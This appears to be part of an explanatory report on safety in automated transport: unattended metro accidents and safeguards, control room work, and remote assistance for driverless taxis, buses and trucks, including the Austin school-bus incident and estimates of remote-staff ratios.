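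Engineers can deal with such errors by measuring the same thing in independent ways and keeping the vehicle still if the results disagree. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the six other Japanese operators of unattended lines already compared several sources of information about a train's direction. The Yokohama operator could therefore have taken the same precaution.

A good safety record can also make people overconfident about a new combination of parts. The stored direction in Yokohama came from motor controllers used on ordinary trains, where a broken direction wire generally blocks the power command too. The line's older trains had no stored direction, so they would not have moved with a broken wire. Waymo's feature for priority vehicles had likewise caused no known trouble of this kind until another part of the software changed. Koopman points out that miles driven with earlier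 software provide little evidence about a new fault.

### What the safeguards can catch

The Office of Rail and Road names EN 50126 and EN 50129 among the key standards for analysing the risks of an unattended railway. EN 50126 sets out how to manage safety throughout a system's life, including by keeping a log of hazards and what engineers have done about them. EN 50129 covers the approval of electronic signalling systems, and a related standard, EN 50128, covers software development. Such standards concentrate on the development process because nobody can test every combination of conditions in complex software.

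**Hazard analysis** is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, such as a train running backwards, and works back to possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a part, such as a wire, and works forward to what happens if it fails. Either method would probably have exposed the Yokohama flaw, but Japanese operators had seldom required such analysis for their vehicles.

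The Cambrian engineers analysed the hazards and recorded that the screen must always match the data in the radio block centre. They missed that a single stopped program could both make the upload fail and stop the screen from matching the data. With driverless taxis, "passes a stopped school bus" is an easy hazard to list, but it is much harder to foresee that a change to the prediction software will cause it. The list is therefore most useful for choosing what to test before every release.

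A **safety integrity level** is a rating of how dependable a safety function must be. Level 4, the highest, means less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The radio block centre was designed for level 4 but GEST only for level 2, and the signallers' check was meant to compensate for GEST's lower level.

Suppose that the upload fails after one restart in 1,000, and that the screen wrongly shows success equally often. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If the same fault causes both, signallers are misled once in 1,000 restarts, or about once in 90 years. These rates are invented, but they show how much depended on the separate route that nobody had specified.

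Engineers can therefore use an integrity level to find a weakness only if they apply it to the whole chain, including the people in it. In Yokohama, the train manufacturer considered the backward-movement detector essential protection, while its supplier considered it a secondary function. Agreeing on a level for the detector might have exposed this misunderstanding. A level would have helped less with the taxis, where no part broke but the software prioritized the wrong thing.

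In an **independent assessment**, someone outside the design team examines the safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. EN 50129 provides for one safety case for a reusable product and others for its use in a particular system. GEST had no product safety case. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an objection of the most serious category because it had not seen a full assessment of the product. Ansaldo STS sent it a review by the French railway SNCF, which was buying a similar system, and the assessor then withdrew the objection.

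But the French system was still unfinished. Its engineers later moved temporary speed limits into memory that survived a restart, which fixed the weakness in France but not in Wales. Lloyd's Register Rail had asked the right question but accepted an inadequate answer. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the problem.

In Yokohama, several of the manufacturer's departments examined the design and recorded no safety findings. An outside assessor might at least have asked which company was responsible for making all the parts work together. At Waymo, internal committees decided on the update and the recall. Outside testing of the update could have given the school district better evidence than the company's assurance, though it might also have missed the remaining problems.

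**Staged release** means giving new software to a few vehicles before the rest. It works best for faults that appear often. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 10,000 days that one car drives. A trial with 100 cars for ten days has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, whereas a fleet of 3,000 would encounter it three times on average in the same period. A trial during the school holidays would reveal almost nothing about how the software handles school buses, however many cars took part.

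Waymo released its November update in stages, yet incidents continued. A short trial would have been even less use in Yokohama, because the train had covered about 522,000 km before the accident. The Cambrian installation was a pilot, and it had been in full use for six years when its flaw came to light. Piloting the system there at least kept the flaw away from busier lines.

**Restricted access** protects against intruders, who could damage the whole fleet through the same connection that delivers fixes. The Office of Rail and Road expects operators, where safety requires it, to let only authorised people access control rooms, hardware and software, including remotely. Operators must also watch for attempted intrusions and have a plan for proving the system safe after one. These rules would not have prevented the design errors in any of the three cases, because authorised people made them.

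Authorised staff can also cause damage by accident. RAIB considered whether a maintenance worker's typing error, a software fault or a hardware fault had corrupted the GEST database, but found no record that anyone had opened the database. Staff had deleted it and allowed the event logs to be overwritten while restoring the service, so the investigators could not confirm that it had been corrupted.

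## What do metro control room staff do?

On a normal day, control room staff mostly check that the automatic system is keeping to the timetable, adjust the service when it isn't, and keep passengers informed. They also deal with problems that unfold over minutes, such as a passenger who falls ill, a door that will not close, or a train that has stopped for something on the track, but the accident in Yokohama happened too fast for them to prevent.

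### The posts and their commands

China's Ministry of Transport divides the work among several posts in *城市轨道交通全自动运行系统运营技术和管理规范（试行）*, its trial rules for fully automatic lines. An operator may combine posts.

| Post | Main work and commands |
|---|---|
| Traffic controller | Follows trains and signalling on the main line, adjusts the service and directs staff on site. Can start up or shut down a train remotely, open and close its doors, apply and release its emergency brakes, and reset its smoke alarm |
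| Depot controller | Has similar commands for trains in the depot, and manages washing, shunting and access to the tracks there |
| Passenger controller | Answers passengers' alarms and help calls, announces disruptions, and passes safety information to the traffic controller |
| Power controller | Switches on the traction power for the day's service |
| Environment controller | Oversees ventilation and similar equipment in tunnels and stations |

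Some lines also have a vehicle controller, who reports equipment faults to the traffic controller. For *A Task Complexity Analysis Method to Study the Emergency Situation under Automated Metro System*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2023) interviewed a vehicle controller from Beijing's automated Yanfang line. They also describe a supervisor above the controllers. During a signalling fault on a Beijing line with drivers, the traffic controller reported to this supervisor, who had to confirm the repair before the controller announced that normal service had resumed.

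A traffic controller can stop a train, hold it or change where it goes, but the software still drives it. In rain or snow, for example, the controller can decide to switch on a "wet-rail mode" that engineers have defined in advance. In this mode, trains may run more slowly, brake more gently and keep further apart.

The controllers' screens show each train's position, its operating mode, the state of its doors and brakes, and how full it is. The Chinese rules require the system to rank faults by severity, flag the serious ones with pop-ups or flashing symbols, and suggest what to do about them. Britain's Office of Rail and Road, in its principles for unattended trains, also expects controllers to receive an alert when the rails become slippery or when someone uses an official access route onto the track.

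The Chinese ministry's limits on equipment faults give a rough idea of how often something goes wrong. On an invented line 30 km long, with 20 stations, 24 platform doors at each stop and 300 one-way trips a day, trains would cover 9,000 km a day and platform doors would open and close 144,000 times. At the highest rates the ministry allows, the line would have about 12 platform door faults, four train faults and one signalling fault a day, or a little under one fault an hour in total. Once or twice a day, a fault would force a train out of fully automatic mode. A well-run line should have fewer faults, but these figures leave out calls from passengers.

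### Routine work

In China, before the first passenger train of the day, controllers confirm that overnight work has finished and that everyone has left the track. They also check that speed restrictions are still in force, the check that failed in Wales. The system then starts each train, which has up to 20 minutes to power up and test its brakes, doors and other equipment. If a train doesn't start, the controller tries again remotely or sends someone to it, and can use a spare train if that fails too.

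The traffic controller also sends an empty train along the line at reduced speed, preferably with a person driving, to look for obstacles and damage. The British principles are less strict. They call for this run after unattended service has stopped for more than 24 hours, or after engineering work has closed part of the line.

During the day, the supervision software corrects small delays. Controllers can hold a train at a platform, add an extra train, or make an announcement on board. Much of the rest of their work is talking to people elsewhere. Uppsala University's *When presence isn't physical* (2025) describes Swedish main-line control rooms as calm places with many screens, constantly ringing phones and quiet conversations.

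The system also handles some problems without staff. Under the Chinese rules, a train that stops up to five metres from its mark moves slowly into place, typically making up to three attempts before it applies the brakes and alerts the control centre. If a smoke alarm goes off on a train at a platform, however, a controller must check whether there is a fire while the doors stay open automatically. Once the controller confirms a fire, the system can hold approaching trains at neighbouring stations and make others pass affected platforms without stopping. A false alarm should therefore delay one train without disrupting the whole line.

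### A passenger alarm between stations

The British principles detail what should happen in an emergency. The Office of Rail and Road noted when consulting on a draft that unattended trains in Britain were mainly airport people movers, so the principles describe what the regulator expects more than what British metros already do.

Suppose a passenger collapses while an unattended train is in a tunnel, and another passenger sets off the alarm.

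1. The train alerts the control centre immediately but keeps moving.
2. Pictures from the relevant camera appear on the controller's screen, so the controller does not have to search for them.
3. The controller speaks to the passengers over the intercom. Every carriage must have a two-way voice link, and the train must raise an alarm of its own if the link fails in any of them.
4. The controller directs the train to stop at the next suitable point, usually a station, where staff or an ambulance crew can meet it.
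5. Once staff have dealt with the emergency, the controller clears the alarm and lets the train continue.

A train between stations keeps moving when the alarm sounds because help could take a long time to reach it in a tunnel. A train standing at a platform stays there, and one that is leaving stops at once if any part of it is still beside the platform. These responses depend only on the train's position, so engineers can program them in advance. But choosing a suitable place to stop depends on what has happened. If there is an emergency at the next station, for instance, the controller may need to stop the train before it gets there or send it through without stopping.

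In the Chinese arrangement, the passenger controller answers the call while the traffic controller manages the train, so they have to share information quickly. Rules issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2025 require tests of the links between passenger alarms and other systems before a fully automatic line opens.

### Restarting after an obstacle

Under the British principles, the person who authorises a train to restart after an obstacle must first record:

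- the suspected cause of the stop
- that the cause has been resolved, and how
- that it is safe to continue.

The record might show that a branch had fallen on the track, staff had removed it, and the line ahead was clear. The train also needs permission from the signalling system and must confirm that it is in a safe condition to move. If it cannot do so within a set time, the operator treats it as a failed train and starts recovering it.

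The equipment can stop the train alone, but restarting it requires both clearance from the equipment and approval from a person. An unnecessary stop usually delays the train by a few minutes, while an unjustified restart could kill someone. It therefore makes sense to let a sensor stop a train on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before the train continues.

The regulator asks for the same record after repeated door faults and when someone opens a train door without permission. Controllers who have to name a cause are less likely to clear an alarm out of habit. Investigators can also use the record.

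Under the British principles, a person's authorisation does not override the other protections, so even a controller cannot send off a train with obstructed doors. Staff have more freedom to bypass faulty equipment under the Chinese rules. If the sensor that checks the gap between the train and the platform doors has failed, staff can check the gap themselves and bypass the sensor. One type of bypass expires after a single departure, so staff must check the gap again before the next train leaves. This keeps the service running, but for that departure the safety of the gap depends on one person's check.

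A respondent to the Office of Rail and Road's consultation wanted a physical inspection whenever detection equipment stopped a train from leaving a platform, because cameras have faults and blind spots. The final principles still do not specify whether the authorising person must be at the train. Sending someone to the train is fairly easy at a staffed station, but in a tunnel it could leave passengers waiting for a long time.

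As with the signallers' check in Wales, the controller needs information from a separate source, such as a camera picture or a report from someone at the scene. The Chinese rules require controllers to verify the conditions at the site, with equipment or by asking staff there, before remotely resetting or isolating anything that affects safety.

### What the driver used to do

Helsinki planned to make its metro fully automatic in 2014. To find out what the change would involve, Karvonen and colleagues carried out three related studies of the drivers' work, reported in *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011). An earlier paper from the project, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), drew on interviews with 12 people and observation of four. The metro organisation chose the participants, so they may not have been typical.

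Besides controlling the train and its doors, drivers anticipated, noticed and interpreted events around them and passed information between other people in the metro system. Karvonen and colleagues warned that automation could harm service and safety if nobody made provision for these other tasks.

On an unattended line, the driver's tasks go to several people and machines. The table combines the Helsinki findings, the British and Chinese rules, and the procedure Niu and colleagues describe.

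| Driver's task | Who or what does it on an unattended line |
|---|---|
| Watching the track ahead | Obstacle sensors, cameras and inspection runs |
| Noticing strange noises or vibration | Monitoring equipment on the train, and maintenance staff |
| Checking that the doors are clear | Door and gap sensors, or station staff if a sensor fails |
| Reporting a platform door fault | Vehicle controller |
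| Answering alarms and making announcements | Passenger controller, often with recorded messages |
| Passing information between the train, stations and control centre | Controllers, using phones, radios and shared screens |
| Noticing that something is about to go wrong | Nobody in particular |

The last task, anticipating danger, is the hardest to reassign. A driver approaching a station may see people pushing near the platform edge and slow down before anyone falls. An obstacle sensor reacts only once somebody is on the track. A controller might see the crowd on camera, but only if they are watching that platform at the time. Platform doors make this kind of anticipation much less necessary, which is one reason they matter so much on automated lines.

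Helsinki has not tested the warning. Its transport operator still trains metro drivers, according to Kaupunkiliikenne's *Become a driver*. Metros elsewhere have run without drivers for decades, so operators can evidently replace most of what drivers do. The study is most useful as a checklist for designers.

China's trial rules are more cautious and require a driver in the cab of every train carrying passengers, because the technology and operators' ability to manage the risks are still limited. The driver watches the track, listens for unusual noises, answers passengers' alarms and checks conditions on site for the controllers. These duties closely resemble those Karvonen and colleagues found in Helsinki, though the driver no longer drives in normal service.

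### How demanding is the work?

Cort's *We're Doing This Together* describes train controllers and drivers as a tightly coupled team, even though they work far apart. When a train is unattended, the controller has to learn from cameras, alarms and passengers what a driver could have explained over the radio.

Niu and colleagues tried to measure how automation changes the work. They compared the procedures for a faulty platform door at four grades of automation, from GoA1 to GoA4, treating each action as a point in a network and each piece of information passed on as a link. The GoA4 procedure had the fewest links per action, and they rated it the least complex. But getting from one action to another took an average of 2.9 links at GoA4, compared with 1.94 at GoA2, where a driver is still in the cab. Longer chains give a message more chances to be delayed or lost, even if having fewer links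 makes the procedure simpler. The comparison covers one fault and the procedures as written, so it is weak evidence of how busy controllers are.

Controllers find emergencies much harder than routine monitoring. *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025) reports a survey of experienced metro controllers in five Chinese cities, with 160 usable responses. They rated emergencies as more complex on nine of ten measures, including time pressure and the number of people and machines involved. They rated the tenth, ambiguity, about the same in both.

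The survey also measured how much controllers trusted and relied on the supervision system. Those who trusted it more relied on it more in routine work, but trust had no significant direct effect on how much they relied on it in emergencies. Interviews suggested that this is because controllers check the same information through several channels in an emergency. This is sensible but takes time when they have little to spare. The survey was not limited to driverless lines, and controllers answered it with managers supervising the room, which may have influenced what they were willing to admit.

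Poorly connected equipment can add to the workload. *城市轨道交通全自动运行场景下的智能管控平台研究* (2024) reports that staff on Shanghai's fully automatic lines have had to communicate by phone or radio and give commands through separate systems, and it describes their workload as heavy. *Design Schemes for FAO Line Intelligent Operation and Control Systems* (2024), a paper on Shenzhen's Line 16, adds that full automation gives traffic controllers more information to combine and some responsibility for the depot. Both papers promote new software as the remedy, so they may overstate the problem.

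A Dutch simulation provides some independent support. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) found that controllers' workload rose when main-line trains drove themselves with a driver still in the cab. The information from the automatic trains did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures. Unattended metros operate differently from these trains, but the finding is a reason to test the control room along with the trains.

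Automation seems to reduce routine work. Community of Metros' *Role of Operation Control Centres (OCCs)* finds that unattended lines typically need fewer day-to-day control centre staff, but more experienced ones to handle incidents. When little goes wrong, staying alert is difficult, and experience may also become harder to acquire. China's trial rules generally require traffic controllers to have at least a year's experience in the job, which they can gain on lines that are not fully automatic. As those lines become rarer, new controllers will have to learn more from exercises. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Simulation of Multi-Position Linkage Platform for FAO Lines*, built a simulator based on Shanghai's Line 15 so that controllers and on-site staff can practise emergencies together.

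## How do remote staff help driverless road vehicles?

A remote worker who helps driverless taxis may see a particular car for only a few seconds, and only because its software has sent a request for help, whereas a metro controller watches a whole line for an entire shift.

Most public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. Six of the companies work on passenger vehicles. The seventh, Aurora, runs driverless trucks, but its remote staff do a similar job. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Markey compared remote staff to the dispatchers who follow an aircraft throughout its flight, but Waymo rejected this comparison because its agents do not keep watch over any car.

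### One request from start to finish

Waymo's reply, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes what happens instead:

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this as a precaution even when it could proceed confidently.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path. The software stays in charge of the car meanwhile, and usually resolves the matter before the answer arrives.
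4. If an answer does arrive, the software decides whether to use it or reject it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car.

The exchange takes a few seconds on average. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean or still has someone inside. Others require judgement about the road. In a 2024 Waymo video, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, then rejoins the road after the agent proposes it.

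This arrangement relies on the software to detect when it needs help. If it misreads a scene with full confidence, it sends no request, so no agent checks the scene. A metro controller can notice a crowded platform without an alarm. The controller also knows what has happened on the line that day, while the agent probably starts with little more than a question and the car's camera images. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, is somewhere in between. Its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

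About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed the Philippine operation at a Senate hearing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The most experienced agents form an event response team, based entirely in the United States, that responds to collisions, talks to passengers and police, and arranges towing.

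NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes how a remote agent helped after a collision. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old hurried into the road from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. An agent who needs seconds to answer could not have prevented the collision, and Waymo does not expect its agents to, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself.

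### Who may move the vehicle?

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. The closest tool it has built is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A member of the event response team could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training. They need it less for now, because Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's regulator had just restricted the cars after some drove into construction zones.

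Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can advise the software, change the destination or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, they can drive it. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets staff move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for somebody to reach it. This is reasonable, since a car stuck in a traffic lane is itself a hazard.

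Remote driving has its own hazards, however. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes from Tesla's reports to the road safety regulator:

- In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, an operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
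- In May 2026, an operator guiding a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The first two cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

Companies file these reports only after crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Tesla has not published how many times its operators have moved a car safely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The three cases show that a remote driver can misjudge a car's surroundings even at very low speed, though the speed limit makes such mistakes less harmful.

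Aurora and May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger services, designed their systems so that staff cannot drive vehicles remotely. Aurora's trucks accept no remote commands to steer, brake or accelerate, which the company says also stops an intruder from driving them. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest manoeuvres that may fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the software must validate each one. If advice fails, however, somebody may have to travel to the vehicle. Motional, a taxi developer whose staff cannot drive remotely either, sends field workers in such cases.

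In Tampere, Finland, driverless buses on line 301 have run without safety drivers since 24 June 2026, and staff monitor them remotely. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reports that each bus carries up to 12 passengers at no more than 25 km/h and stops automatically if it detects an obstacle.

A month later, Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reported that Norway's road authority had approved a larger bus in Stavanger to run without a safety driver. An attendant stays on board to help passengers, and operators in a control centre can watch live through the bus's cameras. The bus needs the operators' permission to change lanes or overtake.

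Stavanger's operators have a more continuous role than Waymo's agents because they must approve certain manoeuvres every time, regardless of the software's confidence level. A slow reply may leave the bus waiting behind a parked van, but should not endanger anyone. The drawback is that someone must be available throughout the trip.

### When a delay is dangerous

A picture takes time to travel from a vehicle to a remote worker, and the reply takes time to travel back. The table gives the one-way delay in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second. It combines figures from the companies' letters with those they later sent to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, published in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

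| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not published | Not published |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not published | Not published |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not published |
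| Zoox | No | Not published | 333 ms |

The companies may measure delay differently. For example, Waymo's figures are medians, while May Mobility gave a general range. Tesla's gap matters most because Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff drive cars remotely on public roads.

A remote driver reacts to a picture that is already out of date, and the car moves further before the command arrives. If the delay is 150 ms each way, the car travels about 1.3 metres during the total delay of 300 ms at 10 mph, and about 4 metres at 30 mph. At 250 ms each way, it travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

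Network delay matters much less for remote advice than for remote driving. If a car has stopped and an agent needs five seconds to study the scene, another tenth of a second makes little difference. But a pedestrian can walk about seven metres in those five seconds, so the software has to check the road again before it acts on the agent's advice.

Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote assistance. It argues that late guidance could still cause harm in a dangerous situation, and that vehicles that pull over when the connection fails are evidently relying on people. Aurora replies that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers, because it can pull off the freeway by itself. Both points have some merit, because a vehicle may need people to continue its trip but not to avoid a crash, provided it can always find a safe place to stop.

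The senator also objects to Waymo's use of overseas agents, partly because of the delay and partly because the agents hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo says that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and that its American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. But distance does add delay across the Pacific, because light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 60 ms to travel 12,000 km, roughly the distance from the Philippines to the western United States. That could explain more than half of the extra 100 ms. The extra delay is still small for a stationary car waiting for advice.

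### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this, at least for Waymo.

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars had passed the bus by the time an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

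Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staff did not make this mistake. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was showing its signals before the software sent the question and still had its stop arms out after the reply. A picture half a second old should have shown much the same scene.

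The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's mistake. The question's wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

The incident also shows that some advice is harder for software to check. Waymo's letter says its cars will not follow a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions. The software can compare a path with what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist in the video. But it sends a question about the meaning of a scene because its own interpretation is uncertain, so it may have little basis for overruling the answer.

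The Austin case therefore does not disprove the narrower claim that the car would reject a path leading to a collision, because it might still have braked if a child had stepped out. It does disprove the broader assurance that the software ignores dangerous advice. The car had correctly stopped without any help, then followed an answer that led it to break a law meant to protect children.

A metro train that has stopped for an obstacle needs clearance from both its equipment and a person before it moves again, but in Austin one remote agent's answer was enough for a Waymo car to pass a school bus. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect a stop arm. Some cars would wait unnecessarily, but the delay seems minor compared with the risk to a child.

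Waymo's existing safeguards focus on the agent. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete more training before returning to live work. This may improve the agent's later answers, but it does not make an ambiguous question clearer. Waymo also measures agents on both correctness and speed, which can conflict when a scene needs a longer look.

It is unclear how many of the other school bus incidents involved a wrong answer from an agent. The road safety regulator's review of the recall may help to settle this, since Reuters reports that the regulator will also look for the causes.

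### How often do people intervene?

All seven companies declined to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff help vehicles. He argues that companies promise to remove human error from driving, so the public should know how much their vehicles still depend on people. In a statement from his office, he called on the companies to be "honest about their technology's reliance on human help".

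Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs, because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. For example, if one fleet sends 10,000 requests a day and agents answer 5% of them, it receives 500 answers, half as many as a fleet that sends 1,000 requests and has them all answered.

This is a good argument against publishing only the raw number. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, and publishing that figure would largely solve the problem. Waymo withheld it too, saying competitors could use such data to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans.

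Waymo's other figures set a rough upper limit on the average time agents can spend helping with each trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 paid trips. The true average must be lower, because agents spend some of their time waiting and some requests come from cars without passengers. Agents therefore cannot be guiding Waymo's cars through most of their journeys, though they could have several short exchanges with a car on each trip.

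May Mobility made a different objection. It said that companies have no standard way of counting interventions and that their rates change quickly as the technology improves, so comparisons between companies could mislead. A regulator could address these problems by defining what counts as an intervention and asking for regular updates.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around them, but the smaller share does not prove that staff intervene less often overall. Motional can also train the software on paths that staff have reviewed, so a remote worker's decision, including a mistaken one, may affect later trips as well as the current one.

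Publishing intervention rates could also do harm if people treated a low rate as proof of safety. A company could lower its rate by making its software less likely to request help. In Austin, the software was right to stop and send a question, but a car that drove past without doing so would have had a lower intervention rate.

Even so, the secrecy makes it hard to judge how well remote staff perform. One wrong answer in Austin would suggest a much higher error rate if agents had answered 1,000 such questions than if they had answered a million. Waymo cites a 2025 independent audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry guidance. The audit is useful for assessing training and procedures, but it does not give an error rate.

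Several of the companies offered Markey further private discussions, so a regulator might be able to obtain the data without publishing trade secrets. The regulator would learn more from how many answers agents gave, and how many were wrong, than from the number of requests. Waymo logs every interaction and measures its agents' correctness, so it should already be able to estimate both.

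## How many vehicles can one person look after?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 taxis, or at least 43 cars per agent. A few people can normally serve a large fleet because most cars need no help at any given moment. This fails when many cars need help at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The fan-out estimate

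Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the **fan-out**. The simplest estimate uses the time a person can leave a vehicle alone and the time each intervention takes:

fan-out = time left alone ÷ time per intervention + 1

If a taxi runs for two hours between requests and each request takes a minute, one person can look after 121 taxis. Dividing two hours by one minute gives 120, and the taxi that the person is helping at the moment is added to that number.

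The result depends heavily on the kind of help a vehicle needs. If a bus like Stavanger's needed permission for a manoeuvre every five minutes and the operator took 30 seconds to give it, the fan-out would be only 11 buses per operator.

Remote driving occupies one person for as long as a vehicle moves, so a driver can serve several vehicles only if they move at different times. If each lorry drives for half an hour and then spends an hour loading, one driver can serve three lorries, a fan-out of three. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled such a service and found that it could run with fewer drivers than vehicles. But a lorry ready to leave might then have to wait for a driver, and demand was uneven over the working day.

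The fan-out formula leaves out this waiting. It gives the right answer only if each vehicle needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. In practice, several requests sometimes arrive at once and sometimes none do, so a long queue will form if the average workload takes up all of a person's time.

### Adding the queue

Call centres have the same problem, and many plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) explains how to apply the formula to remote operators.

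Two numbers go into the formula. N is the number of agents on duty. A is the load, which is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. A load of 5 would keep five agents busy on average. The probability of waiting is then

P = T ÷ (S + T)

where

- S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!
- T = (A^N/N!) × N/(N − A)

The average wait, including requests that agents answer immediately, is P multiplied by the time per request and divided by N − A. As the load, A, approaches the number of agents, N, the difference shrinks towards zero and the wait grows very quickly.

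In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute on average. The centre receives 8.3 requests a minute, which keeps 8.3 agents busy on average.

| Agents on duty | Cars per agent | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125 | Eventually all | Keeps growing |
| 9 | 111 | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 49% | 18 seconds |
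| 12 | 83 | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 67 | 3% | 0.2 seconds |

With a fan-out of 121, nine agents should be able to keep up with requests from 1,000 cars, but three quarters of the requests would have to wait, and a car might stand in a traffic lane for over a minute. Twelve agents would cut the average wait to three seconds. Adding more would make little difference on a normal day.

Larger centres need fewer agents per car, because irregular demand evens out over a bigger fleet. Ten times as many cars would need about 95 agents, rather than 120, to do at least as well as the 12 in the table. A growing company therefore has a sound reason to assign more cars to each agent, even if its software does not improve.

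### What the published ratios count

A ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which vehicles and which people are counted. Waymo's figure of 43 cars per agent is its whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, divided by the number of agents on duty worldwide. Waymo also told Senator Markey in its letter that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If we assume they average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any time, or 23 per agent.

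The letter lists the exact ratio of operators to vehicles as a trade secret. Two weeks later, Waymo's representatives also declined to give the ratio to San Francisco's elected supervisors, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

Staff, like cars, are easy to miscount, because far fewer are on duty at any moment than are employed. May Mobility's letter describes a remote assistant's day as 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work within a little over eight hours. At five such shifts a week, keeping 12 desks staffed around the clock would take about 58 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. The hypothetical fleet above could then be correctly described as having either 83 cars per agent on duty or 17 per agent employed.

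Two staffing figures for Cruise, General Motors' former taxi company, differed widely because they counted different workers. The New York Times reported about 1.5 workers per car, which included the wider operations staff. Shortly afterwards, in November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It also said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, an assistant who was never idle could serve about 33 cars, so Cruise had a fair amount of spare capacity on ordinary days.

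Pony.ai, a Chinese taxi operator, said in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars by the end of that year. That ratio is close to the estimate for Waymo's moving cars, though the companies may define an assistant's job differently.

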